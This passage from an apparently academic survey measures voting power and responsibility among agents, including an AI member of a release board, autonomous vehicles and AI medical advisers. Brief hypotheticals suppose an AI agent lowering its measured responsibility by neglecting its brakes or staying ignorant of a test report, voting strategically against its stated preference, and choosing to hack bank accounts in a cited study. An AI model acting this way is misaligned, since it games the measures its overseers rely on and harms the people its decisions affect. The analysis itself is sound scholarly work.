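(2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 5/8.

The AI system is critical in four of the eight voting patterns, so its Penrose–Banzhaf power is 1/2. Its expected degree of responsibility is 1/8 higher because unanimous votes also contribute to it, even though the AI system could not have changed their outcome alone. The gap is wider in larger committees, where a voter is more often part of a majority larger than necessary. With eleven voters and majority rule, each has power of about 0.25 and an expected degree of responsibility of about 0.40.

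We can close the gap by counting only but-for causes, but that gives up Halpern and Pearl's main improvement, which was to change the definition of a cause so that the votes in an 11–0 election count as causes. Their change is right for an investigator who wants to know who took part in a decision. But someone deciding whether to give the AI system a seat probably wants to know how often its vote will determine the outcome, and 1/2 is the better number for that.

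### Voters who always agree

The Penrose–Banzhaf index ignores how the members of a particular committee tend to vote. Replacing its equal probabilities with realistic ones would take this into account, but a member's recalculated chance of being critical can fail to measure their power. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, reports an example by George Wilmers. Five voters decide by majority. In every vote, at least four of them vote the same way, and the twelve possible voting patterns are equally likely. Everyone's chance of being critical is 0, because even in a 4–1 vote, one change leaves a majority of three. Yet Machover writes that "it would be absurd to claim that every voter here is powerless".

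In *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, Bovens and Beisbart (2008) simplify the example so that the five voters always vote the same way, yes half the time and no half the time.

Perhaps we should ask instead how often a voter is successful, meaning on the winning side. Penrose showed that if a voter votes independently of the others and is equally likely to say yes or no, then

power = 2 × (probability of success) − 1.

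On the release board, each member succeeds in six patterns out of eight, which gives 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, as before. But the five unanimous voters always succeed, so the same formula gives each of them a power of 1, although their chance of being critical is 0. Machover rejects success as a measure because of a different case, in which a dictator and a voter whose vote never counts happen to have similar preferences. The two will succeed about equally often, but it would be wrong to conclude that they have similar influence.

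### Leaders and followers

Bovens and Beisbart argue that we cannot say how powerful the five voters are until we know why they agree. If one of them is an opinion leader whom the others copy, that voter could change every result. If they agree because they hold the same political views, they all have equal power. The probabilities of the different votes can be the same in both cases, so a measure of power also needs a causal model.

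Their measure compares what happens when a voter votes one way with what would have happened if the same voter had voted the other way. Let V be 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails, and let Vᵢ be voter i's vote. P stands for ordinary probabilities and Q for probabilities of what would have happened. Then

D⁰ = Q(V = 1 if i had voted yes) − P(V = 1 given that i voted no)

D¹ = P(V = 1 given that i voted yes) − Q(V = 1 if i had voted no)

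D = P(Vᵢ = 0) × D⁰ + P(Vᵢ = 1) × D¹.

To find the Q in the first line, we start from i's no vote and infer what we can about everything the vote does not affect. We then switch the vote to yes, as in an intervention on a structural causal model, and recalculate everything it does affect. The measure has the same form as an average treatment effect in medicine. Researchers estimate how much a drug would have helped the people who did not take it and how much it helped those who did, then average the two figures, weighted by group size.

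Bovens and Beisbart illustrate this with three judges, and the same numbers can be applied to the release board. Suppose each member votes yes half the time and Ana votes independently. Ben looks at the AI system's vote and votes the same way with probability 0.9. For each member, the table compares the chance of a release when that member votes no with what it would have been if that member had voted yes.

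| Member | Chance of release when the member votes no | Chance if the member had voted yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (leader) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Ben (follower) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Ana (independent) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

When the AI system votes no, the company releases the software only if Ben and Ana both vote yes, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the AI system had voted yes, Ben would probably have followed, and the company would have withheld the software only if Ben and Ana had both voted no. The probability of that is also 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability of a release would have been 0.95.

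The starting point is the same for Ben. If he votes no, the AI system probably did too, and the chance of a release is 0.05. But if Ben had voted yes, the AI system's vote would not have changed, because he follows it. The AI system and Ana would both have voted no with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the chance of a release would have been 0.55.

Ana scores only 0.1 because the other two usually agree and outvote her. Starting from a yes vote gives the same three differences, so these are also the members' overall scores.

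Suppose instead that Ben never sees the AI system's vote and that the two agree 90% of the time because they apply the same standards. If the AI system votes no, the chance of a release is still 0.05. Changing its vote to yes no longer affects Ben's vote, so the chance rises only to 0.55 and the AI system's score drops to 0.5. Ben's score stays at 0.5 and Ana's at 0.1. The chance of being critical is the same in both situations (0.5 for the AI system, 0.5 for Ben and 0.1 for Ana), so it cannot be used to distinguish a leader from a colleague with similar standards.

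We also couldn't use the minutes of the meetings to tell the two situations apart, because they would show the same pattern of votes in both. Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or experimenting by changing one person's vote to see whether the other follows. The company could easily run this experiment with an AI system by showing Ben randomly chosen votes instead of the system's own and seeing how often he voted the same way.

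The measure also avoids Machover's problem with the dictator. If only the AI system's vote counted, it would score 1 and the engineers 0, however often they agreed with it. When everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, the measure equals Penrose–Banzhaf power.

Scores can be negative. Suppose Ana and Ben both distrust the AI system so much that they always vote against it. A yes vote from the AI system then prevents a release and a no vote causes one, so it scores −1. Ana and Ben each score 1 because either could always reverse the result by changing sides, even though the AI system's vote determines how they vote. The measure depends on what a voter could do and leaves out what the voter wants, so it gives the AI system −1 even if the system has learned to vote no whenever it wants a release.

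One might object that voting power should include only the power a person has by voting, not the power to persuade colleagues. Bovens and Beisbart reply that casting a vote can itself affect how others vote. Even when voting is secret, leaders let people know how they intend to vote, and the measure can start from that intention. Their reply is reasonable if we want to know how much influence a member has. A designer choosing a voting rule may still prefer the Penrose–Banzhaf index, because Ben could stop copying the AI system next month without any change to the rule.

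### Power at a single meeting

*How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009) defines power more directly, as the probability that the result would have been different if the voter had voted differently. The leader in its example, whose follower also agrees with probability 0.9, again scores 0.9. But we can also apply this definition to a single meeting, where the reasons for Ben's agreement matter more.

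Ben could agree with the AI system 90% of the time in several ways. He might copy it on 90% of issues and do the opposite on the rest. Or he might copy it on 85%, do the opposite on 5%, always vote yes on another 5% and always vote no on the last 5%. Over many meetings, the AI system's power is 0.9 either way. Suppose that all three members voted no last Tuesday. In the first case, Ben must have been copying, so the AI system could have changed the result by voting yes, and its power at that meeting was 1. In the second case, Ben might have been voting on an issue where he always votes no. The chance that he was copying is 0.85/0.90, so our best estimate of the AI system's power at that meeting is about 0.94.

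An estimate of 0.94 expresses our uncertainty about whether the AI system could have changed Tuesday's result. The system either could or could not have changed it, so the estimate does not mean that it had 94% of some quantity. Beisbart and Bovens distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a voter's power over a series of decisions, where the probabilities may describe how often different situations arise. The same distinction separates particular from general causal claims.

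### Counting partial causes

For Wilmers's original example, Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the first voter influences the other four, the second influences the last three, and so on. The scores then fall from 2/3 for the first voter to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The fourth figure depends partly on what we assume about cases that never occur, but the order is as one would expect.

If the five voters are always unanimous because they share the same views, however, each still scores 0, since changing one vote would leave the other four and the result the same. Machover found this conclusion absurd. Abizadeh also rejects it, because he thinks someone can exercise power over a result without being able to change it. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot is enough to kill, both have helped to cause the death. Someone who thinks power requires the ability to change the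 result could still accept the scores of 0.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, build this idea into a measure of power. For each pattern of votes, a voter on the losing side scores 0 and a critical voter scores 1. Any other voter on the winning side gets the average of their scores in all the patterns where one member of that side has switched and the result is the same. If the voter is still on the winning side but not critical in one of those patterns, their score there is calculated the same way.

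When the release board votes 3–0, any one of the three members could switch. The AI system is critical in the two 2–1 votes where it stays on the winning side, and scores 0 in the one where it switches, so its average score is 2/3. With five voters, a winning voter scores 1 in a 3–2 vote, 3/4 in a 4–1 vote and 3/5 in a 5–0 vote. Under majority rule with equal votes, a winning voter's score is the size of a bare majority divided by the number of votes on the winning side. Abizadeh and Vetta also describe the calculation as a random walk. We remove supporters of the result one at a time, at random, until nobody else can leave without changing the result, and a voter's score is the chance that they remain.

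A voter's power is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each pattern. If all patterns are equally likely, each member of the release board has a power of 2/3, an expected degree of responsibility of 5/8 and a Penrose–Banzhaf index of 1/2. Five voters who are always unanimous each have a power of 3/5.

Abizadeh and Vetta defend the recursive measure by arguing that its idea of partial causation is right and that it meets conditions any reasonable measure should meet. For example, a measure should assign a voter no power exactly when that voter can never be critical. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) tests measures against five further conditions about voters who can veto a result. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, while the recursive measure meets all five. This counts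 in its favor, but Abizadeh and Vetta acknowledge that such conditions can only rule measures out. The case for the recursive measure still depends on whether helping to cause a result amounts to having power over it.

The recursive measure also cannot show which voter, if any, is leading another. On the board where Ben and the AI system agree 90% of the time and Ana votes independently, it gives the AI system and Ben 0.8 each and Ana 0.4. These scores are the same whether Ben copies the AI system, the AI system copies Ben, or both apply the same standards, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of the votes.

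### Power, luck and numbers

The recursive measure gives surprisingly high figures in large electorates. With 1,001 voters and all voting patterns equally likely, a voter's chance of being critical is about 0.025, but the recursive measure gives just over 0.5, which is nearly the same as the voter's chance of being on the winning side (about 0.51). A voter whose vote can never count still gets 0, so the measure avoids Machover's objection to using success. But for an ordinary voter in a large electorate, it comes very close to measuring success, which can be due to luck. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding held that people who usually get what they want because others want it too are lucky rather than powerful.

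In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that people in a persistent minority have less power than people in the majority, even when everyone has an equal vote. Someone who can count on many others to act the same way has what he calls the power of numbers, without having any power over them.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this claim on an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters, who always vote for white supremacy, and 1,000,000 black voters, who always vote against it. The black voters clearly have an objection to this arrangement, but as individuals they seem to have as much power as the white voters. If everyone else votes as before, a white voter who votes for white supremacy joins a winning side of 2,000,001 and scores about 3/4 on the recursive measure. A black voter who voted for it would join a winning side of 2,000,002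 and have almost exactly the same score. Either of them would score 0 by voting against it.

One could reach the opposite conclusion by arguing that if a white voter had voted no, that would have been because something had turned all the white voters against the proposal, so this voter would still have been on the winning side. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning, called backtracking, because it changes the past to explain the different vote. They compare it with a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. If he had not prayed this morning, the forecast would have been dry, and it probably would not have rained. If backtracking were allowed in judging power, he would count as able to make it rain. Bovens and Beisbart also exclude backtracking, which is why changing Ben's vote did not change the AI system's vote.

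Without backtracking, a member of a minority can even have more power than a member of the majority. In another of Ingham and Kolodny's examples, voter 1 usually votes alone against voters 2 to 5, but with probability p, voters 2 and 3 take voter 1's side. Suppose p is 1/4 and voter 1 supports the proposal. Voter 1's expected score on the recursive measure is 0.25 for a yes vote and 0.70 for a no vote. For voter 5, who is in the majority three-quarters of the time, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.56. So voter 1 has more power than voter 5 on this measure whichever way they vote, because only voter 1 is ever critical.

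A defender of the power of numbers must also explain which minorities it covers. Libertarians and Bolsheviks lose most votes too, and Abizadeh does not think equality requires giving them extra votes. He limits the claim to groups defined by social position, such as those based on race, language or class. Ingham and Kolodny answer that if we allow backtracking for those groups, we have no clear reason to forbid it for Bolsheviks, who would also still be outnumbered if their party's leaders told them to vote the other way.

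These objections are strong against the claim about individuals, but they are compatible with an inequality between the groups. The white voters could decide any vote if they acted together, while the black voters could not decide any even if they did the same. We can calculate this without the recursive measure by treating each group as one voter, as Abizadeh did with the parties on his council. The white voters as a group then have a Penrose–Banzhaf power of 1, and the black voters have 0.

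## How is responsibility divided when agents act over time and chance plays a part?

The members of the release board vote once, at the same time, and their votes decide the outcome. Agents in traffic or in a hospital often act one after another, see only part of what the others do, and cannot be sure what their own actions will achieve. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* that structural equations leave out what each agent knew. In the story of Suzy and Billy, for example, the equations don't represent whether Billy knew that Suzy had already thrown.

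Chance causes a different problem, because many definitions hold an agent responsible for an outcome only if it had an option that was sure to prevent it. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. The adviser can choose treatment A, B or C, which lower the chance to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. No treatment is sure to save the patient, so on these definitions the adviser is not responsible for the death even if it picks A.

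A concurrent stochastic game can represent both the order of events and the risks. It consists of agents, states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the agents' combined actions. All the agents choose at once, the game moves to the next state at random according to these probabilities, and the agents choose again. An agent's strategy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

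### An icy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses these games to measure each agent's responsibility for an unwanted outcome. In its main example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction on a snowy road, and each can brake or not. Braking stops vehicle 1 with probability 0.8 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.4. The vehicles crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

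The calculation starts with a number v(A) for every group of agents A. This is the probability of the outcome if A's members keep their original strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely.

| Group whose actual behavior we keep | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both vehicles brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 brakes | 0.6 |
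| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both vehicles | – | 1 |

An agent's responsibility is its Shapley value, which here averages how much it raises this probability when it joins the group. Two vehicles can join in two orders:

- If vehicle 1 joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, which adds 0.48. Vehicle 2 then raises it to 1 and adds 0.4.
- If vehicle 2 joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.2, which adds 0.08. Vehicle 1 then raises it to 1 and adds 0.8.

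The averages are

responsibility of vehicle 1 = (0.48 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.64

responsibility of vehicle 2 = (0.4 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.24.

These add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash if both vehicles had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody.

We can also derive these figures from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness. If braking has no downside and each vehicle is certain that the other will not brake, their formula gives 0.8 and 0.4. These add up to 1.2, but a reduction in risk cannot exceed 1. The total is too high because it counts twice the chance that both vehicles would have stopped if both had braked, which is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, although one stop was enough. The Shapley value counts this overlap once and splits it equally, which subtracts 0.16 from each vehicle's figure and leaves 0.64 and 0.24.

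The scores depend on the vehicles' strategies and are the same whether or not they crash. If vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 does not, the risk of a crash is 0.2, and the scores are 0 for vehicle 1 and 0.08 for vehicle 2. Gladyshev and colleagues also want to hold agents responsible for taking risks when no harm follows, but they point out that we need to decide what to compare the risk with. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up would raise the risk to 0.005%, and stopping in a parking lot would lower it to 0. If we compare the car's behavior with the safest option, as Mu and Najib do, the car is slightly responsible for driving at all. If we compare it with the current risk, the car is responsible only for speeding up. But under the second comparison, the medical adviser who picks treatment A is not responsible either,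 since 55% is lower than 60%.

Mu and Najib argue that their measure is fair because the scores add up to the avoidable risk, agents that contribute equally get equal scores, and an agent that makes no difference gets 0. They also state that widening the outcome never lowers an agent's responsibility, as long as the wider outcome is not certain to happen. This is not always true. Suppose a single vehicle takes a road with a 0.5 chance of a crash and no chance of a traffic jam, when it could have taken a road with no chance of a crash and a 0.4 chance of a jam. Its responsibility for a crash is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, but its responsibility for "a crash or a jam" is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, because the other road also had a 0.4 chance of that wider outcome.

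### Ability inside the measure

Both vehicles did the same thing at the junction. Vehicle 1 is more responsible only because it had better brakes, which it never used. If its brakes had not worked at all, its responsibility would have been 0 and vehicle 2's 0.4, although the crash would have been exactly the same. To calculate responsibility, we therefore need to know what each agent could have prevented as well as what it did.

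Much of this literature builds the same idea into its definitions. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, count a group as blamable for something if it happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes the study of responsibility before the event as the study of "preclusive power", the power to rule out an outcome.

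This is a difficulty for the replacement thesis, because we had to know vehicle 1's ability to stop before we could measure responsibility. A supporter can rightly reply that this ability is itself causal, since 0.8 is the probability that vehicle 1 would stop if we intervened to make it brake. That reply protects the translation of "has power to" into "can cause", but we still can't measure responsibility first and then use the results to do without a concept of ability.

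We could choose a measure that depends less on ability, such as Braham and van Hees's, which counts the sets of actual actions that were sufficient for the outcome. The crash was certain only because neither vehicle braked, so each gets a share of 1/2. But the shares would be the same whichever vehicle had the better brakes, and a court or an engineer would probably want to know which one did.

### Before and after the event

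Backward responsibility is responsibility for something that has happened, and forward responsibility concerns what an agent can prevent or bring about. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference as whether a group was able to avoid a situation or is able to avoid it.

They imagine four leaders, North, East, West and South, who visit a king. North carries a pill with 1 gram of poison, and East carries one with 3 grams. West's pill has 3 grams of an antidote, and South's has 5. A gram of either substance cancels a gram of the other, but 4 grams of either one left over will kill. North and East get access to the king's wine first, then West and South, and none of them sees what the others do. All four drop in their pills. The wine now contains 4 grams more antidote than poison, and the king dies.

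No leader alone could have guaranteed saving him. West and South could have done so together if West had used his pill and South had not, because at most 3 grams of either substance would then have been left over. North and South could have done so by both holding back their pills, and so could East and South. North, East and West could have saved him without South by having only East use his pill. Each of these four groups is backward responsible, because at some point it had a joint strategy that would have worked whatever the others did, and no smaller group within it had one. Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose dividing the responsibility among individuals by the Shapley value. South belongs to three of the four groups and gets 1/2, while the other three leaders get 1/6 each, even though North had 1 gram and East had 3.

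Baier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of responsibility:

- A group is forward responsible if it can guarantee at the start that the outcome will not happen.
- It is strategically backward responsible if at some point in what actually happened it could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- It is causally backward responsible if it would have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the others kept to their strategies.

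In each case, no smaller group within it may meet the condition. They too use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the members.

One of their examples is a car accident with three victims. Four bystanders arrive one after another, each can help one victim, and a victim without help dies. Suppose the first and third bystanders help and the second and fourth do not, so one victim dies, and nobody's choice depends on anyone else's. The shares of responsibility for the death are as follows.

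| Kind of responsibility | First (helps) | Second (does not) | Third (helps) | Fourth (does not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Causal backward | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The forward shares are equal because any three of the four could have saved everyone. The fourth bystander has the largest strategic share because only one victim was left by then, and that victim's survival depended on the fourth bystander's choice. Baier and colleagues give the fourth bystander the entire strategic share, but this does not fit their definition. After the first bystander had helped, the second and third could together have guaranteed that the other two victims lived, so they also form a responsible group. The third bystander therefore gets 1/6 despite having helped. Strategic responsibility measures who had a part in the power to prevent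 the death, so it is a poor guide to who behaved badly.

Causal responsibility also depends on how the bystanders would have reacted to one another. If only the first bystander helps, the other three each have a share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third's share rises to 2/3, because the third's decision to help would have saved two people.

An agent's responsibility also depends on what the agent knew. Suppose two players secretly choose heads or tails, and the bad outcome is that their choices differ. One picks heads and the other picks tails. Baier and colleagues point out that if the model puts the tails player's move second, the definition that Yazdanpanah and colleagues use makes only that player responsible, because choosing heads at that moment would have avoided the outcome. But the tails player couldn't have known this. Baier and colleagues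 require a strategy that avoids the outcome in every situation the player can't tell apart from the real one. Neither player is then strategically responsible alone, and both are causally responsible. This result is better because the players had the same choice and the same information.

Baier and colleagues also proved a connection between forward and backward responsibility, provided that nobody forgets what they have done or learned. If a group is forward responsible, then however the bad outcome comes about, some group within it will be strategically backward responsible. The converse also holds for the smallest groups for which this is true. But defining power as responsibility in every possible bad ending would be circular, because a group is strategically responsible only if it already had the power to prevent the outcome, in the form of a strategy.

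### Two meanings of "could have prevented"

Causal backward responsibility does not require that a group could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Baier and colleagues proved that if we turn a causal model into a game, a group is causally responsible exactly when its actions are a but-for cause. They regard this as an advantage over the Halpern–Pearl definition, under which Suzy is singled out by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, which no agent decided. If two assassins shoot the same person without knowing of each other, we would hold both responsible even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first. This argument is persuasive about moral responsibility, but it doesn't settle who caused the bottle to break.

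Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, developed a translation that separates the agents from their environment. They call the result a causal concurrent game structure, and build it in three steps:

1. Decide which variables are agents' decisions, and treat the values of each as the actions open to that agent.
2. Put the agents in order, so that each acts after the agents on which its variable depends.
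3. Treat the actions as interventions, and use the equations to work out everything else.

Their example is a car with an obstacle detector, controlled by a human driver and a driving assistant. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted. The detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. In the game, the detector can withhold its signal. If the driver and the assistant then follow their equations, neither brakes and the car hits the obstacle. The signal is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome. The assistant's braking is also a but-for cause, because the assistant could have kept driving.

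Kerkhove and colleagues' general result is that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group has a strategy that would produce the opposite outcome while everyone else follows the equations. We need to add the condition that no smaller group within it has such a strategy. For example, the detector and the driver could together have caused a collision, but the pair is not a cause of safety because the detector could have caused one alone.

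To use the translation for causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, we must already know which variables to freeze, so we cannot use it to find such causes. It also covers only one context at a time and excludes chance and loops. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest adding probabilities later, and we could not apply the translation to the icy junction without them.

The equivalence shows where causation and power coincide and where they differ. Suppose the release board votes in secret, Ana votes no, and Ben and the AI system vote yes. Given how the others voted, the AI system could have stopped the release, so its vote was a but-for cause. But it had no strategy that was sure to stop the release, because Ana might have voted yes. "Can prevent" may mean being able to prevent something if the others act in a particular way, or whatever they do. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures how often a voter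 has the first, weaker ability, while forward responsibility requires the second.

### Blame for groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left open how to divide a fishing fleet's blame among fishermen who are almost blameless as individuals. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) proposes a method. In its version of the example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish die if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman believes that at least 10 others will overfish anyway.

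A group's blameworthiness depends on how much it could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and on how difficult coordinating would have been. The formula has the same form as the one for individuals, but considers the group's attempts to coordinate instead of one agent's alternative actions. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating may be so difficult that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, the group's blameworthiness may be close to 1.

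To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions:

- The individual amounts must add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Changing the agents' names must not change the amounts.
- If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one situation as in another, its own blame must be at least as high.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets conditions of this kind. If the 100 fishermen are alike in every respect and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each gets 1/100.

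In another example, a bill needs four yes votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of those five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given these beliefs and costs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, the group's blameworthiness would stay the same and hers would rise to 0.12. If she had believed that pressure would raise the chances by only 3n points, the group's blameworthiness would fall to about 0.32, but hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would matter more.

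These figures are sensible individually, but each depends on one member's beliefs and costs, so together they need not add up to any particular total. To divide a fixed amount of blame, somebody has to choose a single set of beliefs and costs for the whole committee. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that society may have to do this. Their method also allows each agent only one action, so it can't yet handle a series of decisions.

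### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void, or responsibility gap, is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Such gaps can occur even when everyone knows how the others have voted so far. Suppose the release board votes openly, first Ana, then Ben and then the AI system, and all three vote yes. Ana could not have guaranteed a refusal, because the other two could have outvoted her. Ben could not have either, because Ana had already voted yes and the AI system might have done the same. By the time the AI system voted, the first two votes had already decided the outcome. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which leaves the decision to one agent. A company that wants to identify one responsible member after every release therefore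 cannot decide by majority vote.

The Shapley value appears to remove the gap by giving each of the three members a strategic share of 1/3, but whether it does is open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a particular share of the flavor. Cooper would presumably reject their condition that the individual amounts add up to the group's blame. A share of 1/3 may be convenient for dividing a penalty, but it does not mean that Ana alone could have prevented anything.

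Some voids remain even with the Shapley value. In Baier and colleagues' theory, everyone gets 0 if the outcome could never happen, or if all the agents together could not have guaranteed avoiding it. Chance often makes such a guarantee impossible. At the icy junction, there was a 0.12 risk of a crash even if both vehicles braked, so neither has any forward or strategic responsibility, although neither braked. Mu and Najib avoid this result by measuring reductions in risk instead of requiring a guarantee. Only the unavoidable 0.12 risk is assigned to neither vehicle, and if both brake and still crash, both have a responsibility of 0.

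But whether a risk is unavoidable depends on which agents are in the model. Suppose the model also includes a highway authority that failed to grit the road, and any vehicle that brakes on a gritted road is certain to stop. If neither vehicle brakes, the same calculation gives vehicle 1 about 0.51, vehicle 2 about 0.31 and the authority about 0.17. These add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so no void remains. Vehicle 2's score has risen because on a gritted road it could have stopped as reliably as vehicle 1. If both vehicles brake and still crash, the authority is responsible for the whole 0.12. An investigator who finds that nobody was responsible should therefore check whether somebody is missing from the model.

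### Agents that weigh their own responsibility

Designers could also build responsibility into an agent's decisions. Mu and Najib define an agent's utility as

utility = expected reward − λ × responsibility,

where λ is a number that sets how much responsibility counts against reward. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own strategy.

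In Mu and Najib's example, vehicle 1 gets a reward of 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and vehicle 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash reduces vehicle 1's reward by 3 and vehicle 2's by 1. With λ = 10, they report an equilibrium in which the vehicles brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. But the formulas behind this result give a crash probability of 0 when neither vehicle brakes, which contradicts their description of the junction.

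With the original probabilities, vehicle 1 always brakes, because braking gives it a higher reward and lowers both its risk and its responsibility. Vehicle 2's expected utility is then 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it brakes and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 if it does not. Its responsibility for not braking is only 0.08, so λ = 10 reduces the 2.8 by 0.8, to 2, and it still does not brake. It brakes only if λ is above 24. A designer would therefore have to set λ according to the size of the rewards, and a value that makes one vehicle brake may not change what another does.

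An agent that minimizes its responsibility might also do so in ways its designer doesn't want. If vehicle 1 let its brakes wear out until they stopped it only 40% of the time, its responsibility for not braking when vehicle 2 doesn't brake either would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. Starting the game early enough to include the maintenance decision fixes this. Because vehicle 1 could then have maintained its brakes, the calculation again compares its behavior with stopping 80% of the time, and its responsibility returns to 0.64.

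Strategic responsibility depends on what an agent knew, so ignorance creates the same incentive. Suppose Ana has voted no and Ben yes, and the AI system can read a reliable test report before it casts the deciding vote. The outcome to avoid is a wrong decision, either releasing faulty software or holding back sound software. If the game starts with the system's vote and the system has not read the report, it is not responsible for a wrong decision, because neither vote was sure to be right given what it knew. If the game starts when the system could still have read the report, it is responsible, because it could have avoided a wrong decision by reading the report and voting yes only if the tests had passed.

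## How is an agent's hold measured when it works through someone else?

An AI system can affect decisions without having a vote, by advising the person who makes them. Suppose that a hospital's AI system advises a doctor on whether to give a patient a drug. Let A be 1 if the system recommends the drug, D be 1 if the doctor gives it, and O be 1 if the patient recovers. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient will recover only with the drug, so the equations are:

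A = U_A

D = A

O = D

The system recommends the drug, the doctor gives it, and the patient recovers. If we set A to 0, the doctor withholds the drug and the patient does not recover. The patient also does not recover if we set D to 0. The advice and the decision are both but-for causes, so each is a cause by itself under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

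Now suppose that the doctor also examines the patient, and gives the drug only if the advice and the examination both favor it. Then D = A ∧ E, where ∧ means "and" and E is 1 if the examination favors the drug. If E is 1, the advice and the decision are again full causes with a degree of 1. The result is the same for a doctor who follows any advice, even though only that doctor has left the AI system in charge. The two doctors differ in what they would have done if E had been 0, which does not affect the result when E is 1. The degree of responsibility does fall to 1/2 when the advice was redundant because the examination alone would have led the doctor to give the drug.

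People judge the agent who gives an instruction and the agent who carries it out differently as causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports how about 160 British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which a person and an AI system had each caused a theft from bank accounts. When the person had told the system to make money by hacking the accounts, the person scored 82 and the system 62, even though participants thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without the person as without the system. When the person had asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the person scored 51 and the system 80. In another experiment, an AI system instructed a person, and participants consistently rated the person as the greater cause. The ratings seem to include a judgment about who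 was free to choose, which the but-for test does not capture.

### Effects carried by another agent's response

Suppose that an AI system recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. We find that the patient would have lived if the system had recommended treatment E. Perhaps E was the better treatment. But perhaps the clinician would have rejected E and chosen a third treatment that worked. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, proposed a way to separate these possibilities:

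1. Suppose that the system had recommended E, and work out what the clinician would have done from then on.
2. Go back to the actual case, in which the system recommended C, and keep all of its later recommendations as they were.
3. Replace the clinician's actual choices with those from step 1, and calculate the patient's chance of survival.

Since the patient actually died, this chance is the clinician-specific effect of recommending E. If the clinician would have rejected E for the third treatment, then in the calculation the clinician also rejects C for it, so the patient lives and the effect is 1. If the clinician would have accepted E, then in the calculation the clinician accepts the system's recommendation, which is still C, so the patient dies and the effect is 0.

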